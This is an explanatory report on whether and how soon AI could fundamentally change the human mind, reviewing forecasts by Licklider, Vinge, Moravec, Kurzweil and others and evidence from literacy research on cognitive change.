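# Could machine intelligence reshape the human mind this century, and how soon?

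## What would it mean for machines to change the human mind?

*Beyond Humanity* (1996), by the palaeontologist Gregory Paul and the artificial intelligence consultant Earl Cox, is about what follows once people have taught computers to think. In its description of the book, the publisher claimed that science and technology will change "not only our world, but our very minds", and may do so soon. In a press release preserved in a mailing-list message, Enigl's *FWD* (1996), the publisher put the great change within the lifespan of many people then alive. People still make the claim, and it is hard to assess until someone specifies which machines, what sort of change, and what timescale they mean.

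Machine intelligence is another name for artificial intelligence (AI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines as machine-based models or systems capable of tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as writing text. The kind most people now use is the large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text, and for weeks or months a training procedure adjusts the connections whenever the network predicts that text wrongly. They then refine the result, partly by having people rate its answers, and add a chat window and extras such as web access.

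Many forecasts use a stronger notion, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Definitions differ, and the one a forecaster chooses can change the predicted date. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it measures with a score from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. A well-educated adult cannot usually perform brain surgery or draft a tax treaty, so an AI might meet that standard and still fall short on "almost all cognitive tasks". Conversely, a system could do a large share of office work but fail the adult test because it lacks a durable memory. *Definitional alignment before capability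 alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, describes this uneven profile in systems that researchers assessed in 2024 and 2025, which were strong on knowledge but weak at storing long-term memories.

Predicting when AGI will arrive is different from predicting when human minds will change. A chatbot well short of AGI could alter how people think, and AGI could arrive without changing human minds much.

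### A change of mind and a change of society

Suppose an insurance company buys software to decide which claims to pay, then dismisses an assessor with twenty years' experience. Her income and social position have changed, but her mind hasn't, at least not yet. If someone handed her a file the next morning, she could still work out whether the claim was valid.

Now take a colleague whom the company kept on. For five years he has run every file through the software and approved what it recommended. When the system fails one day, he finds that he can no longer reason through a claim unaided. Unemployment figures don't capture this change in his mind. Psychologists call what he did cognitive offloading, the use of a tool or physical action to reduce mental work. The result was deskilling, the loss through lack of practice of a skill he already had.

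Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction, placing lost jobs under labour market impacts and weakened critical thinking under risks to human autonomy. Their notion of autonomy is wider than the mind, though, since it includes whether a person has meaningful options as well as whether her beliefs are her own. The two kinds of change also affect each other. People who lose a line of work stop practising it, and in five years the dismissed assessor may reason about claims no better than her colleague does.

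It is still easy to confuse changing the human mind with replacing it. In the release that Enigl forwarded, the publisher promised an account of "the replacement of human intelligence by cyber-intelligence". Machines could replace people in every job that needs thought without altering a single human mind. That would be a different kind of upheaval from the one in the book's description.

### How deep a change can go

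Minds can change at different depths, and it helps to distinguish four levels.

1. Skills and knowledge. A driver who has followed a satnav for years may not know the way across her own town, and a cook who moves to Lisbon picks up Portuguese. Changes of this sort happen to everyone, and practice can often reverse the losses.
2. Habits of thought and belief. These are a matter of what people do with their skills and what they take to be true: whether someone checks a rumour before passing it on, whether he tries to remember a name before reaching for the phone, whether he puts an illness down to germs or to a curse.
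3. Basic cognitive abilities, meaning general capacities such as attention, reasoning and working memory (holding a few items in mind while using them). After a sleepless night a parent does worse at following a recipe, a conversation and a bank statement, though she has forgotten nothing about any of them. A lasting version of that, upwards or downwards, would be a change at this level.
4. The physical basis of thinking. Every lesson alters the brain a little, so this has to mean something more, namely that something other than ordinary brain tissue does part of the work, or all of it. The nearest everyday case is the cochlear implant, which sends electrical signals to the hearing nerve in place of damaged cells in the inner ear. Even that stands in for a sense organ and does none of the thinking.

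The line between skills and basic abilities is the hardest of these to draw. Psychologists' standard classification of mental abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base; nearly all major IQ tests now follow it. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of broad abilities, as reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has sixteen entries. It helps to draw the line by separating fluid reasoning (roughly, working out unfamiliar problems) and short-term memory from domain-specific knowledge. But it also includes reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge, which hardly anyone acquires without teaching, and it has no separate entry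 for attention.

"Basic cognitive abilities", in the sense above, are the capacities a person brings even to a task she has never practised. They are not the same as psychologists' "broad abilities". This definition suggests a rough test. If a student writes worse essays after a year of having AI write them for her, she has lost a skill. If she also does worse at unfamiliar types of puzzle and at keeping a short shopping list in her head, her basic abilities have probably declined too.

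### Which changes would be fundamental?

This report calls a change to the human mind fundamental if it alters basic cognitive abilities or the physical basis of thinking, or if it alters habits of thought and belief as much and as widely as literacy did. Gaining or losing skills does not qualify by itself. Literacy is the standard for comparison because it is the usual example of a tool that changed thinking and reached most of humanity, although people disagree about how much it changed thinking. A fundamental change could be a gain or a loss.

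This is a working definition, and people can reasonably dispute its threshold. The answer to the whole question depends on where it is set. If any lasting change in what large numbers of people can do unaided is enough, the pocket calculator has arguably crossed the threshold already, and the forecast is true but uninteresting. A higher threshold that counted only a new physical basis for the mind would exclude anything people do with a chatbot, and the forecast would then depend entirely on surgery and brain scanning.

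The middle position has problems too. Literacy took thousands of years to reach most people, so nobody can be sure after three or four years of chatbots whether a shift in habits is on that scale. A critic could also object that the definition excludes skills. If most adults lost the ability to write a page of connected argument, it would be strange to say that nothing fundamental had changed. A defender might reply that a loss so large would soon show up in habits of thought, which the definition covers. Philosophers who accept the extended mind thesis, that tools outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, would reject the boundary between using a machine and being partly made of one.

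### Use, connection and emulation

The most ordinary way for AI to change minds is through use. People ask a system questions, let it draft their letters and take its advice, and their minds change through practice, disuse and exposure, as minds always have. People who hand over a task stop practising it. Those who read hundreds of answers in the same even tone may start to write that way, or drift towards the views common in those answers. Those who use the system as a tutor may end up knowing more than they otherwise would. Because no device touches the brain, the obvious effects are on skills and habits of thought. These effects would be fundamental only if they also changed attention or reasoning, or if they changed habits as much as literacy did.

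Engineers could also connect machines to the brain directly. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Brain signals are noisy, but a trained AI model can translate a pattern of activity into the word or movement the person intended. A device that only reads gives its user a new way to act, such as typing without her hands, but may not change how she thinks. Sending signals in is a more direct way to alter memory, attention or reasoning. In the strongest version, signals travel both ways fast enough for a person to consult an AI as she consults her own memory, and part of her thinking takes place on a chip. The publisher of *Beyond Humanity* advertised a similar idea in 1996, calling it a "direct co-mingling of human consciousness in electronic computer systems".

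Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, would go furthest. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and work out its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections. They would add a model of how each part behaves and run the whole thing on a computer in enough detail to reproduce the person's mental life or behaviour. The physical basis of thinking would change completely, but a perfect emulation would at first have the same skills, opinions and memory as the person scanned. Differences would come later, because the computer's owner could copy, pause or speed up the emulation. The idea assumes, as Paul and Cox state outright in the passage Enigl forwarded, that mind and conscious thought are wholly physical and that people can come to understand them well enough to replicate them. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept that the computer behaves like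 the person but deny that the person's mind has been transferred to it.

### Three dates inside "how soon"

A forecast date for any of these changes could mean the year a technology first works, the year it goes on sale, or the year by which it has affected most people. For the handheld mobile phone, these dates spanned more than three decades. Martin Cooper, an engineer at Motorola, made a call from a prototype on a New York street in April 1973. Motorola began selling a model about ten years later, for nearly $4,000. Mobile subscriptions did not exceed half the world's population until about 2008, and because some people had two, it took longer still for half of all people to have one. Someone in 1970 could have correctly predicted both that a handheld phone would work within five years and that most people would not own one that century.

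Chatbots have spread much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It then announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, the company put the figure at more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide, by the company's own count.

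The total for all chatbots must be higher, but it can't be found by adding the companies' figures together. Google claims a billion users for its Gemini app, and Meta claims more than a billion for its assistant. Those are monthly counts, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 notes in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, while OpenAI's is weekly, and many people presumably use more than one service. Adoption is also very uneven. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Worldwide, most people may not use AI yet.

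This speed is limited evidence of how quickly machines could change the mind, for two reasons. ChatGPT spread over phones and internet connections that people already had, whereas every brain implant requires a surgeon. People can also use a product long before it changes them, since a habit may take years to form and some effects might appear only in people who grew up with the technology. The product also keeps changing. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which, according to Mediasat, monitor a user's connected email and calendar and act without a prompt. Findings about people who typed questions into a chatbot in 2023 may not apply to people who use such agents.

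Which date to forecast also depends on how a fundamental change is defined. If a device durably enlarged one volunteer's working memory, that would count as a change in a basic ability from the day it first worked, though hardly anyone would say that machines had reshaped the human mind. A shift in habits of thought counts only once it is widespread, so a first demonstration of it means very little. A forecast of implants by 2045 can therefore be about an operation on one patient, while a forecast about chatbots by 2030 can be about a change in how a few billion people think.

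## Who has predicted it, for what dates, and how have the dates held up?

Forecasts of this kind go back at least to 1960. In the first well-known one, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that before many years had passed "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". He meant that a person and a computer would work through a problem together, fast enough for the machine to contribute while the person was still thinking. This required no surgery, but computers of the time couldn't do it. A scientist explained a problem to a programmer, waited a week and got back a long sheet of numbers.

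Licklider's evidence was a rough study of himself. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours, and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to learn what he wanted from them. In the partnership he proposed, the computer would take over the calculating, plotting and searching, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

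He took his dates from an Air Force study group, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left about five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He conceded that machines would do the thinking better after that. He therefore saw the partnership as an interim stage, but expected it to be the most creative period in human history.

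Much of the equipment Licklider asked for arrived on time. He imagined a network of shared computers within 10 or 15 years, and the first computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, exchanged messages in 1969. The 1980 estimate for machines working alone was decades too early, so the interim has lasted far longer than fifteen years. His claim that the partnership would think as no human brain had ever thought is harder to judge. An engineer who can plot a graph in one second gets more done, but she may think exactly as she did before when she works without the computer.

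The statistician I. J. Good made a forecast about machines alone, not human minds. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention they need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker that reviewed old AI forecasts, quotes his earlier and bolder guess that the machine would arrive in 1978 and cost roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Both dates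 passed without such a machine.

### Moravec's successors and Vinge's four routes

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a robot surgeon copying a conscious patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer. He expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by about 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2030. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he described intelligent machines as the children of human minds and said people should want these heirs to outdo them. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a review for *Nature*, Casti (1999) reported that Moravec also saw uploading into advanced robots as people's best chance of immortality.

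Moravec did not always distinguish between replacing the human mind and changing it. In the mid-1990s abstract of *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted that growing computer power over the next half century would eventually allow robots to reason like humans. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or "transformed itself", he wrote, depending on one's point of view. Only the second would be a change in human minds, and the robots' arrival would not cause it unless people uploaded their minds.

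The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more careful about both routes and dates. He predicted that technology would create intelligence greater than human, after which progress would speed up so much that nobody could usefully foresee what came next. He called this point the Singularity and listed four ways to reach it:

1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
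2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend largely on hardware, so Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in computers. A critic had pointed out that for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore named calendar years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030".

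His third route, which he called intelligence amplification, is closest to a change in the human mind. He thought it was probably much easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. Some of his proposals were ordinary computer science, such as chess tournaments for teams of people and programs, portable access to networks, and the internet as a joint tool of humans and machines. Others involved links to the brain, and he suggested that one carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. He thought a fast link that added to the brain's existing pathways would be far harder, and wondered whether engineers might have to install it while the brain was still forming, beginning with animal embryos.

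People have since carried out much of the ordinary list. Most adults in rich countries now carry a networked computer. Garry Kasparov played in a match between human-computer chess teams in León, Spain, in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat programs playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely adds much. In chess, at least, amplification was a temporary stage of the kind Licklider expected.

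Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that scenario, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work, and superhuman machine intelligence would never emerge. Hardware did not stall in that way, so this scenario now looks less likely.

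### Paul and Cox's argument

In 1996, Paul and Cox drew a broader conclusion from the same trends. In the press release Enigl forwarded, which quotes their first chapter, they argue roughly as follows.

1. The human mind is wholly physical.
2. People can therefore understand and replicate it.
3. Computing power, neuroscience and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) are advancing so fast that together they will produce the most significant evolutionary development since life began.
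4. So machine intelligence will replace human intelligence, probably "within the lifespan of many who are alive today".

Many scientists accept the first premise, and the argument needs only a weak form of it. The second doesn't follow as easily as it may appear to, because knowing that something can be copied in principle gives us little idea of when anyone will copy it. The Sun is wholly physical and physicists understand well how it shines, yet after some seventy years of trying, no power station runs on fusion. The timescale has to come from the third premise, which relies on three fields advancing together. Computing has advanced enormously since 1996, but faster computers don't guarantee equal progress in neuroscience or molecular machines.

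The fourth step is odd for a different reason. Machines could replace human intelligence without anyone replicating a human mind, just as aeroplanes replaced ocean liners without imitating ships. Premises 1 and 2 matter much more for Paul and Cox's other promise, personal immortality by copying the mind, because that requires a working copy of one particular brain. A clever machine of some other design would not provide one. The two goals could easily be achieved a century apart, or only one might be achieved.

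Paul and Cox don't give a calendar year in the release. Many babies born in 1996 can expect to live into the 2070s or beyond, so on a natural reading the forecast has about 50 years left.

Paul later restated the case without the lifespan claim. In *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?*, Paul (2015) assumed that conscious minds can run on material other than brain tissue and that conscious machines will outgrow human intelligence. He argued that minds that stay in human brains will then be obsolete, and that the way to avoid this is to join the new civilisation by uploading "out of growth-limited biobrains into rapidly improving cyberbrains". On this account, the change in human minds comes after the change in machines and depends on people choosing to upload.

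Paul allowed that the technology might never work, which would end both the worry and the hope. If it does work, he thought, someone will build the machines even if governments forbid it. Vinge had argued similarly that a law against such machines merely ensures that someone else gets them first. Neither argument helps with dates, since both are about what happens once the technology is feasible.

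### Kurzweil's calendar

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published the most detailed timetable, and he has kept its main dates for decades. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he recalls predicting in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse in text so well that people can't tell it from a human. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he repeated that date and added 2045 for the Singularity. He uses Vinge's word differently, to mean the point at which people have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times over, so his Singularity is a forecast about human minds.

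The mechanism is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which computing and other information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calculates that a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. He expects nanotechnology to eventually use that power to add layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud" to the brain. In the 2030s, he predicts, people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to remote computers. He expects the artificial part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part at first, and the whole to be many millions of times larger by 2045. He makes this conditional on people meeting the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges along the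 way, and says their survival is in question if they don't.

Kurzweil's predictions for early brain interfaces have been less steady. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that "in the 2020s neural implants will improve our sensory experiences, memory and thinking". In the introduction to his 2024 book, he expects simple brain-computer interfaces to affect daily life during the coming decade, much as smartphones do now. The devices described aren't quite the same, but the later prediction is more modest and has a later time frame. Casti's summary of the 1999 book gives an even looser date, with direct neural connections feeding information into brains "well before the year 2050".

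Kurzweil has also relaxed what counts as merging. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he argued that AI is already a "brain extender" and that it isn't critical whether the machines are inside or outside the body. On that view, anyone with a phone has begun to merge and the forecast has already partly come true, so its early stages are hard to disprove. A strict reading, in which machines do part of the thinking inside or alongside the brain's own circuits, is much easier to test.

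### From a brain's worth of computing to a date

Moravec and Kurzweil both got their dates by estimating how much computing a brain does and projecting when falling prices would make a computer that powerful affordable. Moravec's version, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), starts with the retina because scientists understand its function well.

- The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
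- In Moravec's experience of robot vision, efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Multiplying gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

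A home computer in 2008 ran at about 10,000 MIPS and had to become 10,000 times more powerful, a little over thirteen doublings, to match the human brain. Moravec allowed 20 or 30 years for this, which puts the match between about 2028 and 2038. He expected a freely moving robot with a human intellect by 2040.

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, a factor of 200 takes only about ten years. Even the factor of ten billion in Vinge's pessimistic case would take about 44 years, as long as that rate held. The main strength of the argument is that, on an exponential trend, even a very large error in the estimate of the brain shifts the predicted date by only years or decades.

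It is a weaker guide to what the machines will do. Moravec scaled up from the retina by weight, which assumes that a gram of cortex does about as much computing as a gram of retina. He also counted only the computing needed to do the retina's job with efficient software. Imitating every cell of a particular brain, as an upload might require, could take far more. As for the dates, Nvidia's RTX 3090 graphics card went on sale in 2020 for $1,499 and performed about 36 trillion calculations per second at standard precision. The units aren't strictly comparable, but this is within a factor of three of Moravec's target, years ahead of his schedule. Kurzweil's target is several hundred times higher than the card's speed.

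Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and Moravec's milestones support this. Moravec thought a robot with 20,000 MIPS might have a mind like a lizard's and could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, perhaps by 2010. In the same article he reported that a few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000 MIPS. Enough processing power therefore existed two years before his date, yet no robot on sale in 2010 could do that range of chores. He also expected machines to advance from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse, a monkey and then a human, but they could write essays and computer programs before they could reliably tidy a kitchen.

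Even if a hardware forecast proves perfectly accurate, more powerful computers won't by themselves change the human mind. If a $1,000 computer with the power of a human brain went on sale tomorrow, it could affect the human mind only through use, connection or emulation. More computing power makes each of these easier, but it doesn't settle whether an electrode can stay in living tissue for decades, or whether a scanner can record what matters about a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another.

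In 2008 Kurzweil expected these things to arrive together because he thought programmers would "ultimately" learn to make intelligent software by copying the human brain. If so, anyone who could build an AI would also know a great deal about how to read, repair and extend a brain. But engineers built large language models without copying a brain, so AI advanced without producing a detailed understanding of the brain. Evidence for Kurzweil's forecasts about machines therefore gives less support to his forecasts about minds. A sufficiently capable AI might do the missing neuroscience itself, but that is a further forecast that needs its own timescale.

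### How the dates have held up

The table separates forecasts about machines from forecasts about minds. Vinge's appears as both because any of his four routes would satisfy it.

| Forecaster | Predicted change | About | Date | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider | Close working partnership of people and computers | Minds, loosely | From about 1965, for 15 years ("10 or 500") | Partnership arrived and still continues; effect on unaided thinking unclear |
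| Licklider, from the Air Force group | Machines alone do much thinking of military significance | Machines | 1980 | Decades late |
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine | Machines | 1978, later "within the twentieth century" | Wrong on both dates |
| Moravec | Household robot with a lizard-like mind | Machines | 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec | Robot with a human intellect | Machines | 2040 | Not yet due |
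| Vinge | Intelligence greater than human | Both | 2005–2030 | Still open; machines surpass people on some tasks |
| Paul and Cox | Machine intelligence replaces human intelligence | Machines | Lifespan of many alive in 1996 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | $1,000 computer matches a brain's processing power | Machines | About 2020 | Wrong by his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | AI passes a strict Turing test | Machines | 2029 | Not yet due; AI has passed short versions |
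| Kurzweil, 2008 | Implants improve memory and thinking | Minds | 2020s | No such product for healthy people; about three years left |
| Kurzweil | Neocortex connects to the cloud | Minds | 2030s | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | Minds many millions of times larger | Minds | 2045 | Not yet due |

Some forecasts of machine intelligence that looked foolish ten years ago no longer do. In 2017 IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists for their predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people were well over 100 years away. The psychologist Gary Marcus gave 20 to 50 years for machines that read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Kurzweil gave 2029. Since then chatbots have become fluent, and AI systems do well on written tests of mathematics and programming that most graduates would fail. Brooks's standard includes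 consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure, and people still argue about how well these systems understand what they read. But for ordinary conversation and written reasoning, Kurzweil's date now looks closer than the other two.

Kurzweil's 2029 prediction can still fail. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. They had instructed the model to adopt a human persona. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a tougher standard, with hours of questioning by a determined judge, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much more difficult than other interpretations of the test.

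Vinge's predicted window closes at the end of 2030. His prediction has arguably come true already if the test is a machine that beats most people at many demanding mental tasks, but it has about four years left if the machine must also have no serious gaps. He also expected the event to be obvious, because it would begin a runaway change that made human affairs impossible to predict.

Few of the forecasts about minds have reached their dates. The clearest test so far is Kurzweil's prediction of implants in the 2020s, which is running late. It is too early to count the larger claims for the 2030s and 2045 as misses. Kurzweil's better record on machines is a weaker reason to trust these claims than to trust his forecasts about machines, because they depend on surgery and brain science, where he has no comparable run of successes.

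Kurzweil's record on machines is also not as good as his reputation. In 2010 he graded his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and their grades split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought this quite good for predictions made ten years ahead. In 2020 he had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements that Kurzweil had made about 2019, and they marked more than half plainly false. Some of those predictions may have been early rather than mistaken, since talking to a computer in ordinary speech became far more useful a few years later, but predictions that are consistently early are still a poor guide to dates.

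### Do forecasters choose dates they might live to see?

Many people suspect that forecasters predict these changes because they want them, and set the date just soon enough to benefit. Some scholars of religion have noticed that the forecasts resemble apocalyptic writing. In the journal *Zygon*, Geraci and Robinson describe a reading on which Moravec and Kurzweil borrow their structure from the Jewish and Christian traditions: the body is slow and mortal, a transformed world is coming, and people will enter it by leaving the body behind. The resemblance suggests a motive for forecasters to choose a date they could live to see, though it can't show that a forecast is false.

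Armstrong and the researcher Kaj Sotala tested whether wishful thinking set the dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and checked whether many fell shortly before the forecaster's expected death, as wishful thinking would suggest. They found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A date 20 years off is soon enough to be interesting, but few people will hold the forecaster to it when it arrives.

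Licklider's 1980 fits that habit exactly, although he took the date from others. Vinge and Kurzweil are partial exceptions, because they named calendar years 30 or more years ahead and didn't change them, so their deadlines have come closer with time. Vinge died in March 2024, six years before his window closes, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. Kurzweil has long said that he hopes to survive until medicine can extend his life indefinitely, so it is natural to suspect him of choosing a date he could live to see, even if that suspicion fails as a general rule. Armstrong and Sotala's result may not carry over to forecasts of uploading, because they tested dates for human-level machines, and a forecaster has much more to gain personally from being uploaded than from such a machine.

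## Have earlier technologies changed human minds, and how fast?

Most forecasts of changes to the human mind are for dates that haven't arrived yet, but older technologies offer some evidence of how far a tool can alter thinking and how long that takes. Literacy is the strongest case, because researchers can compare the billions of people who can read with the hundreds of millions of adults who can't.

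People worried about literacy long before anyone could measure its effects. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) cites an early complaint about cognitive offloading. In Plato's account, Socrates warned that letters would make learners forgetful because they would rely on written reminders and stop using their memories.

### What learning to read does to the brain

People invented reading only about 5,000 years ago. Ventura (2014) points out in *Let's face it* that this is too recent for the brain to have evolved a system for reading. Each new reader has to adapt brain tissue that does something else. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to look for the effects of this adaptation in 63 Portuguese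 and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. The late learners matter most to the design because comparing schooled readers with illiterate people can't separate the effects of reading from those of school. Eleven of the schooled readers also matched the illiterate group in social and economic background.

The visual word form area, a patch low in the back of the left hemisphere, responded more strongly to writing in better readers. Their other visual regions responded more strongly to pictures of every kind, and even the first stage of visual processing in the cortex favoured horizontal patterns, perhaps because Portuguese is written horizontally. A region that processes speech sounds also responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. Nearly all of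 these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

There was some sign that reading competes with other uses of the visual cortex. The word area responded less to faces and checkerboards in readers than in illiterate people. Dehaene and colleagues called the competition modest, since the strongest responses to faces were unaffected and only the surrounding cortex responded less. The reduction for faces was clearest in people who had gone to school as children. The researchers left open whether good readers are worse at recognising faces.

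Later work makes that unlikely. *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), another large imaging study of people with varying literacy, found no reduction in responses to other images. *Does neuronal recycling result in destructive competition?* tested 97 adults from the same social background and found that better readers were also better at recognising objects. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of cause because it randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of lessons, over two weeks, in either letters or spoken language. The two groups' visual responses changed differently, with no clear trade-off between words and faces, though two weeks was too short to produce a response specific to words.

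Brain scans alone can't show how deep a change goes, because learning to juggle alters them too. A better test is whether readers also do better at tasks that involve no reading. Smalle, Szmalec and colleagues compared 20 illiterate adults with 20 matched literate ones in *Literacy improves short-term serial recall of spoken verbal but not visuospatial items*. The readers were better at recalling spoken items in order but no better at recalling sequences of visual positions. On this evidence, literacy adds a skill and also improves short-term memory for speech, which is one part of a basic ability.

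### Luria's villagers

The larger claim is that literacy changes how people reason. The most famous evidence for it comes from Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, when the Soviet government was collectivising farms and opening village schools. In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Luria describes testing five groups there, from illiterate women in remote villages to women who had studied for two or three years and entered a teachers' school. He posed the test problems as riddles during long conversations in tea houses and around campfires.

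In one task, villagers had to say which object did not belong with the others. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and would not leave any out, because the tools were useless without wood. When Luria said another man had picked the three tools, Rakmat suggested the man probably had plenty of firewood. Villagers with only a year or two of schooling grouped such objects by category straight away.

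Luria also used syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. In one, he told people that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya lies in that region, then asked what colour the bears there were. One villager replied that he had only seen a black bear, and that "we always speak only of what we see". The educated groups gave the expected answer at once. Luria concluded that the organisation of thinking can change in basic ways in a relatively short time if society changes sharply enough.

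Other researchers later got similar answers from unschooled people elsewhere, so the main dispute is over what the answers mean. In *Foreword*, his introduction to the English edition of Luria's book, Cole (1976) doubted that the educated villagers had acquired new modes of thought. He suspected that they had learned to apply modes they already had to the odd setting of a psychological test. Luria's transcripts give this some support. Luria told the same villager that England was cold and damp, then asked whether cotton would grow there. The villager replied that if it was cold there, cotton would not grow. His reasoning was sound, though he wouldn't vouch for the weather on a stranger's word.

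If Cole is right, school changed a habit of thought, the willingness to reason from statements one can't check. This second-level change is large because science, law and mathematics all depend on that habit. School may not have changed the villagers' basic capacity to reason at all.

Another problem is that Luria's groups differed in much more than literacy. The educated villagers had been to classes, and some ran collective farms, planned production and took part in public debate. Scribner and Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read it, and they learned it from one another outside school. The researchers tested more than 700 adults on sorting and reasoning tasks thought to be sensitive to literacy. Years of schooling improved performance, but knowing the Vai script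 did not. Script readers did have small advantages on some language tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. These benefits seem to have been about as narrow as the script's uses, which were mainly letters and lists, such as lists of gifts at funerals.

### How long literacy took to spread

Historians estimate that roughly one adult in eight worldwide could read in 1820. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, put the figure at a little over half around 1950, and it is now close to nine in ten. It therefore took nearly five thousand years after the invention of writing for most adults to be able to read.

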